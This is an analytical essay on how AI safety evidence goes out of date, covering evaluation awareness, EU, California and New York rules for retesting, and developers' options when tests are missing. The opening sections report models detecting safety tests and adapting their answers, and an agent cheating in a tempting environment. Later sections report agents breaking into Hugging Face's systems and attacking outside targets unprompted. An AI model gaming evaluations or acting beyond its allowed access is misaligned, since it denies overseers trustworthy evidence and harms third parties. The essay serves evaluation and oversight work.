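A model that can tell a test from real use breaks the same assumption in another way. OpenAI's latest statement on this reached the press on December 3, 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a report by The Decoder, cites the company as saying its newer models can often recognise a test, and adds that such a model may give the answers evaluators expect. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card as saying GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra.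 The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, and Zvi reasonably takes the later model's results as weaker evidence than the same results would have been from its predecessor.

A clean result can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a flaw, and an assessment would catch the flaw 90% of the time if the model didn't recognise the assessment. A clean result would then leave a 0.5% chance of a flaw. If a flawed model recognises the assessment 70% of the time and then hides the flaw, the detection rate falls to 27%, and a clean result leaves a 3.7% chance of a flaw. More tests of the same kind may not help, because the model could recognise them all by the same signs.

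OpenAI research shows that recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests checked how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted success rates substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

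The models also wrote that they might be in an evaluation much more often in tests than in real use. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's November study, the six models did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes studied from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A small experiment on an Anthropic model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). Peralice spent a couple of days on the experiment, tested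 only one environment, and calls the work very tentative. The result may also conflict less with OpenAI's finding than it seems to, because the added line told the model roughly what the benchmark measured as well as identifying it as a benchmark.

Because the error can go in either direction, evaluators may sometimes have to give up on a result. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much test recognition in early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Discarding the runs in which a model says it suspects a test isn't enough to make a result reliable, because the model may recognise a test without saying so. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models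 may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers currently believe. The company has been building more realistic tests from its internal transcripts, but admits that its measures of recognition are imperfect.

OpenAI has begun tracking the gap between tests and real use. A random sample of real conversations has a big statistical advantage because it comes from the current mix of users and the deployed version. If reviewers check 3,000 of them and find no failures, the rule of three applies with no correction for coverage or staleness, provided the reviewers can recognise a failure. But the developer can collect such a sample only after people have started using the system, and even 3,000 clean conversations would probably contain no attempt to build a weapon.

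## What laws require after a change or a fixed period

A developer's own triggers for re-evaluation are voluntary, and it can change them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its fourfold compute rule. A law can require retesting after certain events, on fixed dates, or both. The EU Code uses both, the EU's rules for high-risk systems rely mostly on events, and California's law combines events with a few dates.

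### Light tests and full assessments under the EU Code

Measure 1.2 of the EU Code separates light evaluations at trigger points from full risk assessments. The light evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. If a light evaluation, monitoring or an incident reveals a problem, the developer must test more widely or more deeply, or run a full assessment.

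The Code sets no default trigger point for testing. One company could test at every doubling of training compute and another at every tenfold rise, if each describes and justifies its choice in its safety framework. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it, so it can at least ask the company to explain its choice.

In a full assessment, the developer identifies the large-scale risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The decision must include a safety margin for, among other things, improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment. Before releasing the model, the developer therefore has to plan for its results going out of date.

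### Saying in advance when the argument would fail

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to justify the developer's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold".

Suppose a developer argues that its model adds little to the danger of hacking because it solves only 12% of a set of expert-level tasks and only vetted customers can let it run code. The developer could list two conditions that would each be grounds for updating the report: a score above 25% on the same tasks, and opening the code tool to everyone. If either condition is met, the developer can't easily claim that the change was too small to matter.

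This is one of the best ideas in the Code, because the company commits itself before it has a launch date to meet. CSET similarly points out that companies choose how much risk they find acceptable, but have to define the Code's risk levels beforehand, so they can't adjust them just before a release.

The conditions can still be too vague. If the developer had written "a material increase in hacking ability", people would still have had to argue later about whether an increase was material. Outsiders may also never see the conditions. CSET points out that companies publish summaries of their reports only in limited circumstances, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A security researcher who watched the model solve 40% of the tasks might not know that the developer had promised to reconsider at 25%.

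### Which events require an update

Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The Code gives these examples:

- One of the conditions that the developer listed has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (roughly, what it has access to and can act on) have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or a larger computing budget.
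- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies are building it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments have cast doubt on the earlier tests or have materially improved the methods of testing.

The list covers most of the ways in which evidence becomes outdated, including several in which the model itself doesn't change. A new jailbreak could count, and so could an audit like the one that found faults in SWE-bench Verified. The words "or a similar one" are also useful because, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's database, other developers with similar agents had a reason to check their own justifications.

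An update requires a full assessment, although the developer can reuse any earlier parts that are still appropriate. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the developer must finish both the assessment and the report before the change reaches the market. For other events, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" and gives no figure. It does set deadlines for first reports of serious incidents. The developer has two days if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A company could therefore have to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days but still be deciding two months later whether its safety tests had missed the cause.

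The rule about deliberate changes also applies only if the developer recognises that the change is material. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so even if flattery had counted as a large-scale risk under the Code, it would probably have seen no reason for a full assessment. Event-based rules are weakest when a developer honestly misjudges a change, as OpenAI did.

### The six-month rule and its exceptions

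The Code's fixed period limits the damage from such mistakes. A developer must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can again keep the parts that are still appropriate, so it doesn't have to rerun every test, but it must review each part to decide whether to keep it.

If a company releases its strongest model on January 15, 2027, it has to complete the full assessment by then. But if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report that day and the rest by February 5, 15 business days later. The interim report has to justify the release but doesn't need to include all the test results, so the AI Office may not receive some of them until people have been using the model for three weeks. The company doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release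 the model.

In April the company wants to give the model a web browser. It judges this to be a material change, so it completes another full assessment, updates its report on April 20 and then releases the browser. The next update is due by October 20.

The company can skip that update in any of three situations. The first is when it will release a more capable model in less than a month. If it plans to do so on November 10, it doesn't have to update the old model's report in October. If the old model is no longer among the company's most capable after the release, the six-month duty ends, even if most customers haven't moved to the new one. The event-based duty continues, so a serious incident with the old model would still require an update.

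This exception is reasonable if the launch happens on time, since the company's evaluators are more useful working on the stronger model. If the launch is delayed, the company should have to complete the overdue update immediately. The Code doesn't state this, but repeated delays would otherwise postpone the report indefinitely, which would defeat the Code's objective.

The update is also unnecessary if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every risk the developer has identified.

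The remaining exception is for a model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. The exception is narrow in one way. It omits the word "material", so read literally, any change brings the duty back, and companies adjust their leading models often. But it also removes the fixed date for a model that stays the same while attackers, users and testing methods change. The developer must still monitor the model and act on what it learns, but if it misses a new attack, it has no deadline for re-examining the model. The AI Office could close most of this gap by asking the developer for a one-page statement every six months that lists the new attacks and test methods it has considered and explains why its old results still hold.

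Companies must also review the safety framework itself every 12 months, or sooner if they have grounds to believe it is inadequate or that they are not following it. This review might reveal an outdated result for an unchanged model, but it concerns the company's processes rather than any one model's tests.

Whether companies notice events depends partly on what information they collect. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the AI Office met signatories on July 17, 2026 and discussed how information about the real-world use and behaviour of models could support monitoring and risk assessment, alongside the tests that developers run before release. Such information would be most helpful for noticing gradual changes in users.

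### The dispute over fixed dates

While independent experts were still drafting the Code, companies objected to a proposed duty to report every six months on whether their safety frameworks were adequate and whether they were following them. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a two-page paper, called this duty "not risk-based" and predicted that it would divert safety engineers and researchers into producing redundant documents.

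The paper has no named author, but Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to Germany's economics ministry on February 10, 2025, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025).

Google's German subsidiary made a similar complaint in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which the register lists under *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025). It argued that drafting and releasing reports every six months "keeps essential personnel away from core business".

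Microsoft proposed that companies report updates to their frameworks, and update their Model Reports "as deemed necessary based on major shifts in a model's risk profile". The proposal sets no fixed schedule for these updates. It also doesn't specify who would decide that one is necessary, but in practice the company would have to, since nobody else would know about most of the changes.

The complaint about staff time is a serious one. Suppose an update takes five specialists four weeks, and a company has two models that qualify. Two updates a year for each model would take 400 working days, or nearly two people's full-time work. A company of Microsoft's size can afford the salaries, but few people can run a good biological or hacking evaluation, and rewriting unchanged sections takes them away from testing.

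Even so, Microsoft objects to reporting rather than to regular testing, since its own safety framework already promises new evaluations at least every six months. If the company is doing those tests anyway, most of the extra work is writing them up, and a short report that refers back to unchanged results shouldn't take much.

If a company relies on its own judgement of "major shifts", someone outside it needs to be able to notice when that judgement is wrong. The same paper asked the drafters to weaken this check. It objected to giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access and asked for the Code to recognise alternatives such as outside research and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws). Google's paper opposed mandatory third-party risk assessments. Each request is defensible by itself, since outside access carries security risks, but together they would have left the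 company to decide when its results were out of date, with fewer outsiders able to show that it was wrong.

The next draft, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), kept the reporting duties. It removed the performance indicators, which Google's paper had also attacked, and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". Twelve industry associations replied in an open letter that the draft was a step in the right direction but that its reporting obligations were still too cumbersome (Agence Europe, *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*).

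The final text partly addresses the objection. Reviews of the framework are now due every 12 months instead of every six, or sooner if a problem arises. The six-month duty covers only the most capable models and has exceptions. The regular reports go to the AI Office, not to the public, which addresses some of Google's concerns about trade secrets. Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, agreed that the final Code was simpler than the early drafts but still found the testing duties very extensive and vaguely worded. Bitkom is right that the wording is vague, though some of that vagueness is the flexibility that companies had asked for.

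Microsoft and Google accepted the compromise. By July 31, 2025, Microsoft had signed the Code and Google had confirmed its commitment, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025). The drafters were right to keep a date, since companies have some reason to overlook events.

The Commission can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance. An older model could therefore be in use for more than two years before its developer has to show that its evaluations meet the new rules.

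### Substantial modification of high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk* systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and those used as safety components in regulated products. These rules cover the finished system, while the Code covers the underlying model. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* to check that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those for accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

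Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. If the company starts selling it to monitor current employees, the tool needs a new assessment even if the code is unchanged, because the first assessment never considered that purpose. Changing the colour of the screen would not require one.

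The Act also says that if a system keeps learning, changes its provider planned and described in the first assessment and the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. The applicant-ranking company might plan to retrain its tool every month on new applications, with limits on how far its accuracy may fall for any group. Retraining within those limits wouldn't require a new assessment.

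This design suits predictable changes and would help with a system like the invented coding assistant CodeBot. It works only if the provider can foresee how the system might change and measure whether it has stayed within the limits. If the provider had set limits only on code quality, the plan would have let CodeBot's refusals weaken without anyone checking them.

The rule sets no general expiry date for assessments. When an outside body certifies a system, Article 44 limits the certificate to four or five years, depending on the type of system. But providers can do their own assessments for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and those assessments have no fixed lifetime. Providers must keep monitoring their systems, but an unchanged hiring tool could rely on the same conformity assessment for a decade, even if the pool of applicants changed a great deal.

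None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission had said that most of the rules for high-risk systems would start on August 2, 2026 or August 2, 2027, but an amending law postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

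Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that wants to avoid the rules therefore has a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even when an update would make it safer.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) instead relies on companies to design and carry out their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). *Trust but Verify* defends this approach as a way to produce evidence for later laws while nobody knows enough to write detailed rules.

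SB 53 mainly ties its requirements to deployment. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer has annual revenue above $500 million, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This definition does not cover a chatbot that gives wrong dosing advice to one customer at a time.

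SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company could choose a fourfold rise in effective compute, and another could rely on a committee's opinion. Readers can at least see the rule and criticise it. Developers have to comply with their frameworks once they publish them, so a trigger that was voluntary can become legally binding.

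The drawback is that precise promises become riskier. If a company promises to repeat its tests every three months and finishes three days late, as Anthropic once did under its own policy, it may have broken the law. A competitor that promises to retest "when appropriate" faces much less risk. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California must make as it starts to apply the law. For outdated evidence, it may be the most important of those choices, because a framework that doesn't clearly state when to retest gives the state very little to enforce.

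SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that they specify, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This gives the state some view of internal use, but a developer may have no assessment to summarize if its framework didn't call for one in that period.

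Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit happens whether or not the developer notices a change, so it could catch a series of small updates, each of which didn't seem substantial on its own. It will add less if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework, because the auditor could then approve an inadequate framework every year.

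### Who decides that a change is material

In all three systems the developer decides first, but with different amounts of freedom. Under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, it must apply a legal definition, and a regulator can show that it did so incorrectly. The EU Code does not define "material", but it sets a standard of "reasonable grounds" and gives examples, so the AI Office can ask what a reasonable company would have concluded. California lets large developers write the test as well as apply it.

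When a developer says that the law didn't require new tests, this may mean only, under SB 53, that the change fell below a threshold the developer set itself. An assessor should ask what the threshold is, when the developer set it, and what measurement put the change below it.

The penalties differ even more. The EU can fine companies for breaching the AI Act, but not for breaking a promise in the Code. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53. A company about to launch a major product would hardly notice a fine of that size, though it might care a good deal about a public lawsuit from the state's attorney general.

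| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must repeat | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Measure 1.2 | Points that the developer sets and justifies | Light tests | The developer; the AI Office sees the trigger points | €15 million or 3% of turnover, for breaching the AI Act |
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 (event) | Something materially undermines the safety justification | Any part of the full assessment that no longer holds; before release if the developer is changing the model | The AI Office, and outside evaluators with some exceptions | As above |
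| EU Code, Measure 7.6 (date) | Six months, for the most capable models, with exceptions | The same, with an updated Model Report | As above | As above |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Substantial modification | Conformity assessment | The provider or an outside body, depending on the system; national authorities enforce | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 53 (event) | New or substantially modified frontier model | Transparency report, with a summary of risk assessments from large developers | The state's attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
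| California SB 53 (date) | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services receives it; the attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |

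## What developers and regulators do when evidence is missing

A developer may discover shortly before launch that an important test is missing or out of date. It can run the test, narrow the safety claim, restrict access, assume the danger is present, delay the release, or release the system and monitor it. The pharmacy chain in the earlier example had never tested whether its assistant would help someone plan an overdose during a long conversation. The table shows what each choice would mean for the chain and when a developer can defend it.

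| Choice | What the pharmacy chain would do | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Run the missing test | Simulate several hundred long conversations with distressed customers | The test is sensitive enough, and a bad result would change the decision |
| Narrow the claim | Say that it has tested the assistant only on short conversations | The people relying on the claim will see the limit and can act on it |
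| Restrict access | End every conversation after five messages | The danger depends on users or features that the developer can really exclude |
| Assume the danger is present | Pass anyone who mentions an overdose to a pharmacist | The safeguards would be good enough if the assumption were true |
| Delay the release | Launch next month instead | The harm could be severe, and the developer knows what it is waiting for |
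| Release and monitor | Launch now and have a pharmacist read suspicious conversations | Problems would show up early, and the developer could reverse them |

The chain can combine several of these. For example, a five-message limit might take an afternoon to add and would protect customers while the chain ran the test.

### Running the missing test

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI couldn't fully trust the result because the model might have seen the answers during training. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

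Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its Preparedness Framework.

A small test put together just before a launch can confirm a danger but can seldom rule one out. Two new flaws were enough to prove Astra's ability, even though the test had only 20 tasks. Failing all 20 would have been much weaker evidence that Astra lacked the ability, because its true success rate on similar tasks could still have been as high as 14%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

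### Narrowing the claim

OpenAI also wrote a new test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the break-in and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards, so it had no result for the product as people would use it. It published the figures but said they described behaviour under the test conditions and "not normal production use". This is a good way to report such a result because readers can see which configuration it applies to.

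The limit also turned out to matter because Astra did attack outside targets in some of the UK AI Security Institute's exercises. These attacks are compatible with OpenAI's result, but a headline saying that Astra no longer attacks outside systems would have been wrong.

A narrower safety claim protects users only if it changes how they use the system. If the pharmacy chain limits its safety claim to short conversations in a technical document but lets customers type for two hours, the claim is accurate but doesn't make them any safer.

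### Assuming the danger is present

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and applied the safeguards for that level. OpenAI was claiming that the agent was safe enough to release even if it had dangerous abilities.

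When a developer classifies a model as High capability as a precaution, an assessor no longer needs to know whether the model can help someone make a weapon, but does need to know whether its filters would block such requests. The developer still has to keep measuring capability, because the model may have reached the next level.

OpenAI kept measuring Astra, and on August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation.

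OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1. If it had waited for certainty, its staff could have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days. The best argument for precautionary classification is that developers can easily relax stricter controls later, but a successful attack is hard to undo.

Strict safeguards also stop honest people. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. A developer that classified every new model as dangerous would cause these interruptions for little benefit, and outsiders would learn nothing from the classification.

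### Delaying and restricting a release

OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development. After the Hugging Face incident, it could no longer assume that its training environments would contain its models, so it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held back a large training run until August 28, when it said that new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards at every stage of training.

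Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the missing test is to find a problem. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of a dangerous flaw and the test would catch it 90% of the time. Waiting for the test would prevent a bad release in 4.5% of cases. Leaving aside false alarms, the delay is worthwhile if releasing the flawed system would be more than about 22 times (1 ÷ 0.045) as bad as waiting. A shop might reasonably decide not to hold back its chatbot for a month, but a developer whose model could help someone attack a power grid should wait much longer.

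When OpenAI released Astra, it at first limited the most dangerous part, the advanced cybersecurity abilities, to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, while everyone else would get a version that refused more requests. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is still a lot for a Critical model, so OpenAI also relied on filters and monitoring of suspicious accounts. It claimed that these safeguards together "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

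OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3, 19 business days after the company first said it could not rule out the Critical level. That is a short time to strengthen and test safeguards for a new level of danger, although some of the work had started earlier and several teams could work in parallel. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework during those weeks, so an assessor should record which version the company applied on the day of release.

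Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, thinks a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This rule goes too far, because the abilities that make a system dangerous also help defenders find flaws, and good safeguards can make a dangerous ability acceptable. It would also punish companies for being candid. She is more convincing when she worries that competition leads companies to release products they haven't tested enough.

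Restricting access also does not prevent harm that a model causes without a malicious user. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any customer asking them to. OpenAI's plan for Astra treats misuse and unauthorised actions by the model as separate dangers that each need safeguards.

### Publishing the evidence late

As Campos noted, Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its system card, so outsiders could not tell whether Google was still running the safety tests or had finished them and was writing them up. If the tests were finished, the decision to release may have been sound, and the delay only prevented others from checking it. If they were not, Google released the model without knowing the results.

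A developer can avoid doubt about which tests it finished before launch by publishing a one-page list on launch day with each test's name, the version tested and the date the test ended. The full report can follow. Until the developer publishes at least the list, an assessor should treat the tests as missing. When the full report comes out, its test dates matter more than its publication date, because a test that ended after the launch cannot have been a reason to launch.

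### When no outside evaluator is available

The EU Code normally requires independent outside evaluators to test a model for each large-scale risk. Appendix 3.5, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, exempts a developer that searches early and still can't appoint anyone qualified. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must also promptly notify any evaluators it identifies.

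A developer that uses this exception may still release the model, but when deciding whether the risks are acceptable, it must account for the extra uncertainty from having no outside evaluation. The Code doesn't specify how. For example, a developer that considers a score of 55% on a hacking test dangerous might normally accept a model that scores up to 45%, but only up to 40% without an outside evaluation. If it accepts 45% either way, it hasn't accounted for the uncertainty.

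One of the Code's recitals supports this cautious reading. It stresses the precautionary principle for risks where missing or poor data do not yet allow a complete assessment.

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators inside and outside the developer should get enough computing power, engineering support and information about the model, including its system prompt and past results. Where appropriate, they should also get the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods, including time to design the test, fix errors in it and analyse the results. This is a guide, so a shorter test doesn't automatically break the Code. But if a card mentions that an outside group had the model for three days, the assessor should ask what the group had to leave out.

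A search of 20 business days followed by an evaluation of 20 business days takes eight weeks. To launch on March 1, 2027, a developer would have to open its call for evaluators by January 4, even if negotiating a contract took no time. A developer that started in February would have too little time for both, and it should not be able to use the exception, because the Code requires the search to be "early."

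A search for evaluators can also fail because the developer offers bad terms. Few serious evaluators would accept two days' access and a ban on publishing. An assessor should ask when the developer opened applications, what access and how much time it offered, who applied, and why it turned them down.

The AI Office may soon be able to check more easily developers' claims that they found no qualified evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report from October 2026, describes a system the Commission is developing to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their financial and managerial independence from the developer. The office selected 20 organisations for the July workshop, partly for their experience with high-quality evaluations. Qualified evaluators may be scarce, but a large developer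 that claims to have found none should have to explain why.

### What the European Commission can find out

The first draft of the Code named the AI Office as a possible tester before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models*. In the final version, developers choose their own outside evaluators. The AI Office can still test a model under the AI Act, but only in certain circumstances.

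The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it requested from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of scientific experts. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API or other means, including source code. The Commission can fine developers that refuse access. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can also require developers to correct problems or reduce risks.

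These powers are strong but slow to use, because the Commission has to consult the Board, explain its request and give the developer time to respond. It will rarely be able to get missing evidence before a launch.

So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to August 24, 2026, five days earlier than Mondaq does. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes that providers of the most advanced models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

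News reports made the safety checks look broader than they probably were. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received requests, mostly about safety and copyright. According to Mondaq, however, the requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The questions about safety, outside evaluation and monitoring were a separate set, and the Commission has not published a list of the recipients.

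Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that by November 9 all the companies had replied and the AI Office was still analysing their answers. Three days earlier, the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' attacks on other organisations. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the office asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

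Four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic basic questions about AI incidents. The companies had filed incident reports, but Virkkunen said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had sometimes learned of incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. An information request can't fill that gap, because the companies don't have the information.

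It is also unclear how far the law covers a company's internal tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing but do if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Some legal experts think the Act covers only models already on the market. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported in October that the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. If the official is right, the Commission can act after an agent escapes but has little basis for checking beforehand whether the test environment is secure. For this reason, the internal-use column of a coverage table will often stay empty.

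The Commission wants to rely less on companies' answers. It is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and has appointed a scientific adviser to support model testing. A shortage of staff may be the bigger constraint. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had recommended 100 for the safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate.

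If testing a model for one risk takes five people 20 working days, testing it for all four of the Code's named risks takes 400 person-days. At that rate, half of the 40 people, working only on these tests, could assess roughly 11 models a year. That would cover the leading releases, but not every new tool or update.

### What public institutes add

The UK's AI Security Institute has no AI law to enforce and depends on developers for access to unreleased models. It can't order a developer to run a test or postpone a launch. Its testing of Astra was still valuable because it revealed a problem that OpenAI's honeypots had missed, and people deciding whether to use Astra could read about it in OpenAI's system card.

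An institute's findings provide little evidence about the parts of a model it could not test. An assessor should ask the same questions about the institute's access as about any other outside tester's, and should also ask whether the developer could influence what the institute published.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It can test some models without an agreement. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its model weights, and found them much easier to misuse and manipulate than leading American models. DeepSeek had mentioned no severe-risk tests of its R1 model, so CAISI provided evidence missing from the developer's own reporting. The American government has an interest in how Chinese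 models compare with American ones, so others have good reason to repeat the tests, and they can do so because the weights are public.

For closed models, companies have often decided which public bodies get access. For example, Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency before the AI Office's powers took effect.

A newer idea is to place outside evaluators within the company for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's, as METR's team now has at Anthropic. This could reveal problems in internal use that a tester with an API key would never see. The AI Office will hold a workshop on the idea in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists open questions, including how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see internal incident records, and when a company may delay or redact their reports. It also suggests that a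 redacted report could state whether the missing passages affect its conclusions, a practice that deserves wide use.

### What monitoring can catch, and when

Developers often respond to remaining gaps in the evidence by promising to monitor the system after release. For Astra, OpenAI uses classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review the action before the model continues, but through the API the task stops.

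This kind of monitoring can prevent harm that takes several steps on the developer's own servers. An agent that breaks into a company has to look for a weakness, write an attack and run it, and a monitor could interrupt it at each stage. Monitoring is much less likely to prevent harm that comes from a single answer, because someone who gets a dangerous recipe can close the chat and do the rest where the developer can't see.

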